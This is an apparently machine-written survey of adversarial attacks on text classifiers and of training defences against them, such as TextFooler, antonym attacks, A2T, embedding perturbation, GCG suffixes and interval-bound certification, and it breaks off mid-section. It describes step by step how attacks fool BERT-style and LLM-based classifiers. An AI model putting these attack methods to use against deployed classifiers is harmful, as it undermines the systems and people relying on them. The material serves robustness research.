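# Adversarial training of text classifiers: robustness to edits that keep the label and to edits that change it

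## Edits that keep the label, edits that change it, and how attacks find them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, or determine whether two questions mean the same thing. Developers usually build one by training a neural network on thousands of texts that people have labelled. For each new text, the network computes a score for every label and outputs the highest-scoring one. A general-purpose language model can do the same job without task-specific training. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes a set-up in which the model receives an instruction and the text, then answers in ordinary words, which software maps to a label.

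Classifiers that do well on ordinary test data can still go wrong when someone changes a word or two. They may change their answer when the edit preserves the meaning, or keep it when the edit reverses the meaning. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered texts to the training data, mostly to prevent the first error. In 2022 researchers began to test on text whether this training makes a classifier more likely to miss a real change of meaning.

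### Two opposite errors

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, show both errors in a single classifier, using a pair of questions from Quora: "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" The classifier correctly labelled them duplicates, with 92.2% confidence. Changing "digital" to "digitized" in the first question made the classifier switch to non-duplicate, with 92.3% confidence, although the question still meant the same thing. Changing "difference" to "sameness" instead gave the two questions opposite meanings, but the classifier still labelled them duplicates, and its confidence rose to 97.6%.

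The swap to "digitized" is a label-preserving edit, a small change after which a careful human would still give the same label. The swap to "sameness" is a label-changing edit, after which a careful human would give a different one. An exact definition requires a way to determine the true label of any text, including texts outside any dataset. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, assume a labelling oracle, a function that returns the true label of any input, or a "garbage" symbol for an input that nobody could label. They worked on image classifiers, and in their experiments they replaced the oracle with a panel of people, accepting a new label when more than 70% of the panel agreed on it.

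Write f(x) for the classifier's label and O(x) for the oracle's. Both definitions start from a text x that the classifier gets right, so f(x) = O(x). Chen and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of edited text x′:

- x′ is a fickle adversarial example if synonym replacements from an agreed list turn x into x′, f(x′) ≠ f(x), and O(x′) = O(x).
- x′ is an obstinate adversarial example if replacements from an agreed list of meaning-changing words turn x into x′, f(x′) = f(x), and O(x′) ≠ O(x).

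Either way, the classifier is wrong about x′. The agreed lists matter because obstinate examples would be trivial to find without some limit on the edit. Tramèr and colleagues point out that any input from another class that the classifier puts in x's class would then count.

These definitions are hard to apply because they depend on an oracle, and nobody can ask a panel about each of the hundreds of edits that an attack may try on one text. Research on fickle examples mostly relies instead on the assumption that the edits keep the label. The definition that Tramèr and colleagues give for images has no condition on the oracle. It includes any change below a fixed size that flips the prediction, on the assumption that changes so small cannot alter the label. Attacks on text rely on the same assumption for synonyms.

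There are several older pairs of names for the same two things. Tramèr and colleagues use "sensitivity-based" and "invariance-based" adversarial examples. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, use "oversensitivity" and "overstability", and the latter is also called "undersensitivity". They point out that faint noise doesn't change what a picture shows, but changing one word can change what a sentence means. In a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880, for example, it can change who moved or when. Because most edits to a sentence alter its meaning, they found faithful paraphrases hard to generate, so they built their attack on overstability instead. It added a distracting sentence that shared many words with the question but did not answer it. Across sixteen reading-comprehension systems, the average F1 score, a measure of overlap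 with the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

### The tasks and the models

A few datasets recur in this research. Two are for natural language inference, in which the classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

- SNLI holds about 570,000 such sentence pairs, which its makers derived from image captions.
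- MNLI, also written MultiNLI, holds about 433,000 pairs from transcribed speech, popular fiction and government reports, and its language is more complex.
- Quora Question Pairs, or QQP, asks whether two questions are duplicates.
- IMDB consists of 50,000 film reviews, about 215 words long on average, with the labels positive and negative.
- MR has the same two labels for single sentences from film reviews, about 20 words long.

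The classifiers are nearly always BERT or RoBERTa. BERT, from 2018, is a neural network that learned general patterns of language from large amounts of unlabelled text. Researchers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. Its common "base" version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. RoBERTa, from 2019, has the same design but changes the initial training on unlabelled text. Both are much smaller than the language models of 2026, which limits how far results on them apply to newer models.

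### The parts of an attack

An attack is a procedure that looks for an adversarial example, starting from a given text. The difficulty is the number of candidates. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, count them for synonym attacks. If a text has N words and each has M possible substitutes, every position has M + 1 options (the original word or one of the substitutes), and after subtracting the unaltered text there remain

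(M + 1)^N − 1

edited versions. A sentence of 20 words with 5 synonyms for each word gives 6^20 − 1, or about 3.7 × 10^15. A computer that classified a thousand versions per second would need more than 100,000 years to go through them. Attacks therefore examine a small and well-chosen part of the space.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library for such experiments, splits every attack into four interchangeable parts. A transformation proposes replacement words. Constraints reject proposals that seem to break the grammar or shift the meaning. A search method decides which words to change and in what order. A goal function defines when the attack has succeeded, for instance when the predicted label differs from the original one. The library includes 16 published attacks rebuilt from these parts, and many of them share most of their components.

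| Attack | Source of replacement words | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Neighbours in a word embedding | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Most important word first |
| BAE | Guesses of a masked language model | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Most important word first |
| PWWS | Synonyms in WordNet | No change to stop words | Most important word first |
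| Antonym attack of Chen and colleagues | Antonyms in WordNet | One word only, part of speech | Most important word first |

A word embedding assigns each word a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. WordNet is a database that records synonyms and antonyms of English words. A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words around it. The choice of source affects whether an edit keeps the label. Yoo and Qi note that words with similar embeddings tend to be real synonyms but may not fit the sentence, whereas a masked language model's predictions fit the sentence but may mean something else. For example, "great" and "terrible" both fit in "The film was ___".

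TextFooler, PWWS and BAE date from 2019 and 2020 and are still in regular use. *RTD-Guard* (2026) tests a detector of adversarial text against all three. It considers only word swaps, on the grounds that spell-checkers catch most attacks that rely on typos, and that attacks that rewrite whole sentences succeed less often and drift further from the original meaning. The older attacks also remain in use partly because the TextAttack library makes them convenient to run. *RTD-Guard* and *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) both rely on this library, and the latter acknowledges that its support for newer methods is limited, with coverage only up to 2021.

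### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that most later work on fickle examples uses or adapts. The attacker needs only to submit texts to the classifier and see the labels and scores it returns. The attack runs as follows on the review "Perfect performance by the actor", which a BERT classifier labelled positive with 99% confidence in an example from Morris and colleagues.

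1. It ranks the words by importance. For each word w it deletes w, queries the classifier again and records how far the score of the correct label Y falls: I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w), where X is the text and F_Y the score for Y. If the deletion alone makes the classifier switch to another label, the rise in that label's score counts as well. Stop words such as "by" and "the" drop out of the ranking.
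2. For the top-ranked word, say "perfect", it collects up to 50 nearest neighbours from an embedding that its makers tuned for finding synonyms. Each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word, on a scale where 1 means the same direction in the embedding.
3. It keeps only the neighbours with the same part of speech as the original word.
4. It puts each survivor into the sentence and compares the new sentence with the old one by means of the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns whole sentences into lists of numbers. Candidates below a similarity threshold go.
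5. It submits the remaining versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, the attack ends and returns the one most similar to the original sentence. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowered the score of Y most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

Here one swap was enough. With "spotless" in place of "perfect", the classifier labelled the review negative with 100% confidence.

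Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing an average of 16.7% of the words. On IMDB it fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with 6.1% of the words changed, and on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0%. The attack needed about 166 queries for an MR sentence of about 20 words, so it visited very little of the search space. Most of that efficiency comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked the positions at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the MR sentences correctly. The sentence check makes the attack somewhat weaker but improves the text it produces. For "their computer animated faces are very expressive", the full procedure replaced the last word with "affective", while the version without the check replaced it with "diction". Human raters gave the original and edited texts the same label in most cases, but by no means all.

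The published description of TextFooler and its working code differ on some settings. According to a comment in the TextAttack version, the original code used a word-similarity threshold of 0.5, not the 0.7 given in the paper, so the synonyms behind many published results are looser than the paper suggests. The same version allows nouns to replace verbs, edits only the hypothesis in inference tasks, and skips the sentence check for texts of fewer than 15 words, which would include the five-word review above. The attack never changes stop words, and its list of them includes "not", "no", "never", "nothing" and contractions such as "isn't". This helps keep the label, because the attack cannot delete a plain negation.

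### Antonym and negation attacks

Attacks for obstinate examples instead try to change the true label while leaving the model's prediction the same. This is laborious for images. Tramèr and colleagues edited pictures of handwritten digits, and with the largest changes they allowed, people saw a different digit in 37% of cases when the edits were automated and 88% when they were made by hand. Text is easier because dictionaries list antonyms. Chen and colleagues look up antonyms in WordNet, order the words by importance as TextFooler does, require the same part of speech and replace a single word. They replace only one because each further reversal could undo the effect of the one before. This limit also makes it practical to try every edit, since a 20-word sentence with 5 antonyms per word has only 100 edited versions. In one MNLI example, employers are still driving in the premise and continue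 to operate motor vehicles in the hypothesis. When the attack replaced "employers" with "employee" in the hypothesis, BERT still predicted entailment, with 99.5% confidence.

No human checks each edit, so the attack uses the WordNet entry in place of the oracle, which sometimes gives the wrong result. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the premise "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still entails that we should have some outdoor activities after "great" is replaced with "bad", because the entailment rests on the second half. To limit such cases, they attack only labels that an antonym is likely to flip. On MNLI they attack entailment and contradiction but not neutral pairs, since a hypothesis that the premise left open usually stays open when one word is replaced by its opposite. On Quora pairs they attack only duplicates, because an antonym will rarely turn two different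 questions into the same one. They judge that antonyms change the meaning most of the time, but give no figure. Some of the attack's recorded successes must therefore be cases in which the classifier was right to keep its answer.

The restriction also limits the method to tasks with sentence pairs. Chen and colleagues tried a dataset of toxic comments, but adding toxic words fooled the classifiers almost every time, so they could not use it to compare training methods.

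The negation attack in the same study negates a verb, turning "I can do it" into "I can't do it", or removes an existing negation. Both attacks derive from *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018), which studied systems that write replies in technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Its "should-not-change" tests paraphrased the user's messages or introduced small errors. Its "should-change" tests negated the first verb of each utterance or replaced a word with its antonym, so that "You need to install Ubuntu" became "You need to uninstall Ubuntu". The study scored each system's replies by comparing them with the reply that suited the original message. A good system should lose points on a should-change test, since the old reply no longer fits.

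The systems lost almost none of their score. One of them scored 5.94 on technical verbs with normal input, 6.06 after negation and 5.85 after antonym swaps, and neither difference was statistically significant. Machine-written paraphrases should have made no difference, but they lowered the score to 4.25, so the system reacted more to rewording than to a reversal of the request. All of these scores are low, and the replies did vary in wording after a negation, but their technical content barely changed. In a second task, where two programs chat to find an entry that their databases share, Niu and Bansal replaced every word except the names of entities with random words. The programs finished the task 95% of the time, compared with 94% with normal messages.

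Swapping in an antonym and adding "not" are only two of the many ways to change a text's meaning. *FLUKE* (2025), a set of robustness tests, also includes partial negation, negation by prefix and double negation. *Sentence Smith* (2025) swaps who did what to whom, which changes the meaning without introducing an opposite. People can also write such edits themselves, changing a test text as little as possible to change its label. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) groups this practice with the search for obstinate examples. Newer and larger models still have trouble with negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for most models on plain prompts and significantly lower accuracy for all of them on negated versions. A separate measure of sensitivity showed that the models respond internally to the negation, but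 this response often does not affect the answer.

### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds. A synonym attack succeeds if the prediction changes and an antonym attack succeeds if it doesn't, so a lower rate is better for the classifier in both cases. Papers use different denominators, and their rates are comparable only if the denominators match. Under TextFooler, the accuracy of InferSent, an older classifier for SNLI, dropped from 84.3% to 3.5%, so the attack overturned correct answers on 80.8% of all test pairs. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the whole test set in this way. Dividing by the 84.3% that the classifier originally got right gives 95.8%, the figure Jin and colleagues publish.

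An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unmodified test data. Synonym attacks have a 0% success rate against a classifier that labels every review positive, because no synonym swap can change its prediction. That is a perfect result for the defence, but the classifier's clean accuracy on a balanced set of reviews is only 50%, and every edit that turns a positive review into a negative one yields an obstinate example.

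## Adversarial training on examples that flip the prediction

Training against synonym attacks has to aim for accuracy on both the original and the edited texts. Adversarial training includes both in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with parameters θ predicts the label y for the text x. It is usually −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is 0 when that probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

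Write S(x) for the set of allowed edits of x, for example every version that swaps words for listed synonyms. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that solve

min_θ E[ L(θ, x, y) + α · max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x′, y) ]

E is the average over the training set, and α sets how much the edited texts count. The formula contains one search inside another. The inner search, the attack, looks for the allowed edit with the highest loss. The outer search, ordinary training, adjusts θ to lower both losses. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, which has only the worst-case term. S(x) is far too large to search in full, so training uses whatever edit the attack finds in place of the true maximum.

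The same label y appears in both terms, so the objective assumes that no edit in S(x) changes the true label. If an edit does change it, the inner search tends to select that edit. Suppose the substitution list for "great" contains "terrible". A good classifier will give "positive" a low probability after that swap, so the loss against the old label is high and the search picks the swap. Training then teaches the classifier to label the review "positive" even though it now calls the film terrible. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, state the assumption explicitly. Two of their tasks guarantee it by construction, and for the others they checked a random sample of attacked texts by hand. Adversarial training with synonym attacks usually includes no such check.

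### The A2T algorithm

Adversarial training is slow when the inner search runs an attack like TextFooler inside the training loop. According to Yoo and Qi, most earlier studies of text used this method only to show that a model can learn to resist the attack it was trained on. They designed A2T ("Attacking to Training") to make the procedure faster.

1. Train the model for one epoch, meaning one pass through the training set, on unmodified texts.
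2. Shuffle the training set and attack its texts one after another, using the model as it now stands. Keep each successful edit together with the original label, and skip texts on which the attack fails. Stop when the edits number 20% of the training set.
3. Train for one epoch on the original texts plus the edits, with α = 1, so that the two losses have equal weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, each time with new attacks on the updated model.

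Edited texts thus make up about a sixth of the training data in each adversarial epoch. Image researchers usually generate new adversarial examples for every mini-batch, the small group of examples after which a network updates its parameters. Attacks on text need extra networks to check their edits, and these don't fit into a graphics processor's memory alongside a BERT model in training. A2T therefore generates its examples in bulk before each epoch, so they target a slightly earlier version of the model than the one trained on them.

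Yoo and Qi chose the 20% share based on early trials. When they later varied it from 0 to 100% on IMDB, the model trained with 20% was more robust than the others, so attacking more texts did not steadily improve robustness. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* reports a similar result for a simpler procedure that adds ready-made adversarial examples to the training set. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, BERT became more robust as the training set grew, but the improvement levelled off at four to five times the original size.

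A2T saves most of its time in the ranking of words. TextFooler's ranking takes one query per word, which for an IMDB review can mean hundreds before the first replacement. A2T uses the gradient instead, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each number of the input. The importance of the i-th word is

I(x_i) = ‖∇_{e_i} L(θ, x, y)‖₁

where e_i is the embedding of the word and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. One pass forward through the network and one pass back give this number for every word at once.

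A2T then works down the ranking and tries up to 20 synonyms for each word, taken from an embedding like TextFooler's that is tuned for synonyms. Its constraints are stricter than TextFooler's. Each synonym must have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.8, and the attack may change at most 10% of the words. A2T also compares the edited text with the original using DistilBERT, a small network, and rejects any version with a similarity below 0.9. DistilBERT uses about a tenth of the memory of the Universal Sentence Encoder. During training, the attack stops after 200 queries per text.

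Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds with TextFooler and 5,988 seconds with A2T. Switching TextFooler to gradient ranking, with no other change, reduced its time to 8,760 seconds, so the ranking accounts for about three quarters of the saving. The procedure is still slow. At about six seconds per review, attacking 4,000 reviews (20% of Yoo and Qi's training set) takes more than six hours on the same equipment, and the algorithm does this three times. Failed attacks add more time, although the limit of 200 queries should shorten each one.

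### What A2T does to its own attack and to clean accuracy

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB, MR, SNLI and Yelp (business reviews). They then ran the A2T attack on 1,000 test texts from each dataset, now with up to 2,000 queries per text.

| Model and dataset | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, A2T training | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, A2T training |
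|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 42.9% | 12.7% | 93.97% | 94.49% |
| BERT, MR | 20.9% | 13.2% | 85.40% | 85.61% |
| BERT, Yelp | 25.4% | 11.5% | 96.34% | 96.68% |
| BERT, SNLI | 53.3% | 15.6% | 90.29% | 90.16% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 34.3% | 12.4% | 95.26% | 95.57% |
| RoBERTa, MR | 18.6% | 12.1% | 87.52% | 88.03% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 19.9% | 7.6% | 97.26% | 97.45% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 48.4% | 8.3% | 91.56% | 91.16% |

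The attack succeeded less often in every case. Clean accuracy rose slightly on all three review datasets and fell slightly on SNLI. The success rates against ordinarily trained models are low compared with TextFooler's because the constraints are so strict. A rate of 12.7% means the model resists an attack under these constraints, but a less constrained attack will succeed more often. Attacks not used in training also succeeded less often in most tests.

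Part of the gain comes from having more training text. As a control, Yoo and Qi used back-translation, in which a program translates each text into German and back. This added about as many new texts as A2T did, but without an attack. On IMDB it lowered the attack success rate against BERT from 42.9% to 33.1%, a third of the improvement from A2T. On SNLI it lowered the rate only from 53.3% to 48.3%, so nearly all of A2T's effect there must come from the choice of edits.

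A second version of the algorithm, A2T-MLM, differs only in taking its replacement words from BERT's guesses for a masked word, so its edits preserve meaning less reliably. Training with it also made the model more resistant to its own attack. On SNLI, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 77.9% to 37.1%. But clean accuracy dropped for both models on all four datasets, most on SNLI, where BERT lost 2.4 points and RoBERTa 3.0. Yoo and Qi attribute the drop to replacements that change the meaning of the text entirely. The edited text goes into the training set with its old label, which is now wrong.

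They found another sign of the same problem in models that had not been adversarially trained. RoBERTa, the more accurate model, resisted the A2T attack better than BERT on every dataset but did worse than BERT against A2T-MLM. They hypothesize that when an edit changed the meaning, RoBERTa more often switched to the new correct label, which counted as a success for the attack. BERT would have wrongly kept the old label and so appeared robust. No human judged these edits, so this remains a conjecture, but it fits the drop in clean accuracy.

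The small changes in clean accuracy under A2T suggest that its synonyms mostly keep the label. They don't rule out that the model has become worse at detecting edits that change the label, because ordinary test sets contain few pairs of texts that differ in one decisive word. Chen and colleagues later tested A2T models with antonyms for this reason. Yoo and Qi compared the vectors from which BERT's last layer computes the label. After A2T training, the vectors for an original text and its adversarial version were closer together on average, for all six attacks they tried. This could happen because the network recognises synonyms or because it is less sensitive to single words in general, and the distance alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

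### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) separate methods that add adversarial texts to the training data, as A2T does, from methods that apply the perturbation inside the network during training. The second group perturbs embeddings, the numbers that the network uses to represent each word. Unlike words, these numbers can change by tiny amounts. This makes the inner search much easier, because the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest for all words of the text together.

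Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, introduced this approach for text, using an older type of network called an LSTM. Let s be the embeddings of all the words in a text, joined into one long list. The perturbation is

r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇_s log p(y | s)

The vector g points towards embeddings that make the correct label more probable, so r shifts the embeddings in the opposite direction by a distance of exactly ε. Finding r takes a single gradient step, and training then adds the loss at s + r to the ordinary loss. Miyato and colleagues also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed average and spread, because otherwise the network could make them so large that a shift of ε no longer mattered.

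They also tried virtual adversarial training, a variant that works on texts without labels. It finds the small perturbation that changes the network's output most and penalises the size of that change, using the network's own prediction in place of the label y. On IMDB this reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%, matching the best result at the time. Random noise of comparable size helped less than any of the adversarial methods. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient and barely affects the loss. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) classes virtual adversarial training as regularisation, which uses penalties to smooth a model's behaviour, and describes such penalties as usually needing less computation than adversarial training but sometimes giving less protection against targeted attacks.

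Later methods take several smaller steps. The standard procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a small random perturbation, then repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the loss and shortens it whenever its length exceeds ε. FreeLB (2019) and SMART (2020) applied similar gradient-based perturbations to BERT-like models. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is, and requires no synonym list or second network to check the result. The steps are also fast enough to compute a new perturbation for every mini-batch, so each perturbation is based on the current model.

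The drawback is that the perturbed points match no real sentence, because a vocabulary is a finite set of points in the embedding space and a gradient step almost never lands on one of them. An attacker can only type words, so this training prepares the model for inputs it will never receive. Miyato and colleagues therefore proposed their method only as a way to improve ordinary accuracy, not as a defence.

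The assumption about labels is also harder to check here, because nobody can read a perturbed embedding and say what its label should be. Distance in the embedding space does not reliably show whether the label should change. In the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was one of the ten nearest neighbours of "good", because both words fit in the same places in a sentence. In a positive review, a step from "good" in the direction that increases the loss may well move towards "bad", while the training label stays positive.

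ASCC, a 2021 method, bases the perturbation on actual synonyms. For each word, it allows every weighted average of the embeddings of the word and its substitutes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. This region is called the convex hull. For "good", "fine" and "decent", it is a triangle with the three words at its corners. As Yoo and Qi describe it, training then targets the worst point in the hull. Every sentence an attacker could build from the synonym list corresponds to a choice of corners, so a model that gave the right answer everywhere in the hull would resist all of these sentences. But a gradient search can miss the worst point, so this training does not prove that the model is stable. Most of the hull also still consists of points between words.

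Embedding perturbations help somewhat against real word swaps. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* compares several methods on BERT. With ordinary training on MR, the model kept 5.4% accuracy under TextFooler. PGD raised this to 11.4% and FreeLB to 7.3%, so TextFooler still caused errors on most of the sentences that the classifier got right without the attack. The gains were larger on SUBJ, where the task is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Accuracy under attack rose there from 25.3% to 46.9% with PGD and 44.4% with FreeLB. Clean accuracy changed by less than one point in every case.

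### Classifiers built from large language models

Howe and colleagues applied adversarial training to classifiers up to about a hundred times the size of BERT, built from two families of openly available language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The last layer of a language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) as a possible continuation of the text. They replaced this layer with a small one that scores the labels, then trained the resulting classifier for three epochs on 20,000 examples of a task. The tasks included spam detection, IMDB, and judging which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful or less harmful.

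Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends ten tokens to the text instead of swapping synonyms. In each iteration it uses the gradient to find promising replacements for single tokens, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. The appended tokens are usually gibberish. For example, after the attack, one legitimate email about a failed download ends with a string of words that includes "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". The email's correct label stays the same because the attack leaves the original text intact.

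Adversarial training starts from the finished classifier and proceeds in rounds. In each round, the program attacks 200 training texts using the current model and adds the results to a growing pool. It then trains on 1,000 examples, taking up to 800 from the pool and the rest from the 20,000 clean texts. The first round therefore has 200 attacked texts and 800 clean ones, while the fourth and later rounds have 800 attacked and 200 clean, a far higher share of attacked text than in A2T. Once the pool holds more than 800 texts, the program ranks them by how recent they are and by how high their loss is, averages the two ranks into a number r_i, and samples with weights proportional to exp(0.005 · r_i). A text whose r_i is about 140 higher is twice as likely to be drawn. Most of the sampled texts are therefore recent failures, but older ones still appear occasionally.

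The attack also got stronger during training, from 8 iterations of GCG at the start to 64 at the end. When the attack strength was fixed, the model soon resisted nearly every attack and learned little from later rounds. To keep the amount of compute similar across model sizes, the largest models went through 5 rounds and the smallest through 60.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. These tests ran the attack for 128 iterations, twice the maximum used in training. With more rounds, the success rate of the attack used in training fell below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total because each round took more. Attackers could still make progress by adding iterations.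 For a model of fixed size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double to maintain a 2% success rate. Results were mixed on attacks that training did not include.

These suffixes keep the label for a different reason than synonyms do, and training on them may have a different side effect. It rewards a model for ignoring the end of a text, but a real reviewer may end with a sentence that reverses everything before it. None of the three attacks in the study adds such a sentence.

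Running GCG for every new example is expensive. Howe and colleagues suggest that methods that perturb a model's internal numbers might be more efficient, and He and colleagues study one for classifiers of the same kind. Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation from the embeddings to the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token at some layer in the middle. The objective has the same two terms as before, with the worst hidden state within a distance ε in place of the worst edited text:

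min_θ E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + λ · max_{H̃ near H(x)} ℓ(f_θ(x; H̃), y) ]

Here ℓ is the loss, H(x) is the hidden states of the text, H̃ is the perturbed hidden states, and λ plays the same role as α. PGD carries out the inner search, and eight steps of it take about two thirds of the training computation.

He et al. reduce this computation in two ways. They compute the perturbation on a copy of the model that omits the quarter of feed-forward neurons that matter least to the loss, then apply it to the full model. They also freeze the model's parameters and train only a small correction to the hidden states, which amounts to 0.0118% of the parameters. Together, these changes save 29.6% of the computation per step on average, with what they call a moderate loss of robustness. The correction has to cover a span of tokens at the end of the text. When it covered only the last token, from which the model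 makes its prediction, attacks still succeeded because later layers carried over the disturbance from neighbouring tokens.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, work with models that output a score instead of a label. Some rank search results, and others grade a chatbot's answers during its training. One of their methods is a single PGD step on the embeddings, with the resulting loss added to the clean loss. For typos, token swaps and inserted sentences they use a different penalty. If s(x) is the score of the original text and s(x′) that of the edited one, the penalty is

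w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

with a weight w that they tune. It applies only when the edit raises the score, since an attacker who wants a bad passage to rank first has no use for an edit that lowers it. The model remains free to mark a text down when an edit spoils it. The objective at the start of this section allows no such freedom, because it demands the old label after every permitted edit. A penalty in one direction is easy to define for scores, where higher always means better. A classifier that sorts sentence pairs into entailment, contradiction and neutral has no such order among its labels.

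## Certified training with interval bounds

A failed attack shows only that one search found no error. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a classifier of film-review sentences. HotFlip, an attack that uses the gradient to choose characters or words to replace, was allowed up to three typos and could not change the classifier's negative prediction for "you've seen them a million times". If each typo replaces a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, that sentence has only 2,951 altered versions, so a computer can try them all. One version, with the single typo "sern" for "seen", changed the prediction to positive.

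Checking every edit shows conclusively whether any of them changes the prediction, but it only works for small sets of edits. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let every word of a film review change to a listed substitute at the same time, which gives the median IMDB review 10^31 versions. For sets this large, the alternative is a certificate, a proof by calculation that no edit in the set changes the prediction.

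Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, because the proof can fail on texts where the classifier is stable, making certified accuracy too low, and the attack can miss errors, making accuracy under attack too high.

### Boxes around synonyms

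Both teams used interval bound propagation (IBP), a method already used for image classifiers. It replaces each number in the network's calculation with an interval that is certain to contain it, whichever edit the attacker chooses.

1. For each position in the text, take the embeddings of the original word and all its listed substitutes. Record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These limits, ℓ_j and u_j for coordinate j, form a box that contains all the words.
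2. Push the box through the first layer. A linear layer computes z = Σ w_j x_j + c, with fixed weights w_j and a constant c. The output is largest when each positive weight meets the upper limit of its input and each negative weight meets the lower limit. This gives the interval [m − r, m + r], where m = Σ w_j (ℓ_j + u_j)/2 + c and r = Σ |w_j| (u_j − ℓ_j)/2.
3. Do the same for every other operation. For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with 0), apply it to both ends of the interval. For a product of two uncertain numbers, compute the four products of their end points and keep the smallest and largest.
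4. At the last layer, compare the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of every other label. If the correct label still wins, no listed edit can change the prediction.

Suppose a classifier's embeddings have two coordinates, a and b, and it predicts "positive" if the score 2a − b is above 0. For a word and its synonyms, a lies in [0.8, 1.2] and b in [0.1, 0.5]. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the highest is 2 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 2.3. The whole interval is above 0, so the prediction is certified to be positive for every synonym, however many there are.

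The interval is wider than it needs to be. Suppose the list contains just two words, at (0.8, 0.1) and (1.2, 0.5), with scores of 1.5 and 1.9. The lower bound of 1.1 comes from the corner of the box at (0.8, 0.5), which matches neither word. If a positive verdict required a score above 1.2, both words would pass but the proof would fail. The convex hull that ASCC uses would be tighter. Here it is the line segment between the two points, where the lowest score is 1.5. But a box is much easier to propagate through the later layers.

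Jia and colleagues reduced this slack by adding a small trainable layer that transforms each word's embedding before the box is computed. Training can then arrange the embeddings so that the box fits closely around a word's synonyms. Without this layer, their convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on IMDB development data.

Huang and colleagues limited the attacker to δ edits per text. One box per position would ignore this limit by allowing every position to change at once, so they worked with whole sentences. Let x₀ be the embeddings of the original sentence and p those of a version with a single edit. They stretched each single edit by the factor δ, to x₀ + δ(p − x₀), and took the convex hull of these points and x₀. This region contains every sentence with up to δ edits. When δ = 2, for example, a sentence with two edits lies halfway between the two corresponding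 stretched points. The program passes the stretched points through the first layer and uses intervals only after that.

### Training on the upper bound

Interval bounds say little about a network that learned in the ordinary way, so both teams also trained on them. Let L_up(θ, x, y) be the loss that results when the correct label gets its lowest possible score and the other labels their highest. Certified robust training then minimises

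(1 − κ) · L(θ, x, y) + κ · L_up(θ, x, y)

over the training set, where κ sets the weight of the worst case. Adversarial training has the same structure but uses the loss on whatever edit the attack found. The two estimates lie on opposite sides of the true maximum:

loss on the attack's edit ≤ max over S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ≤ L_up(θ, x, y)

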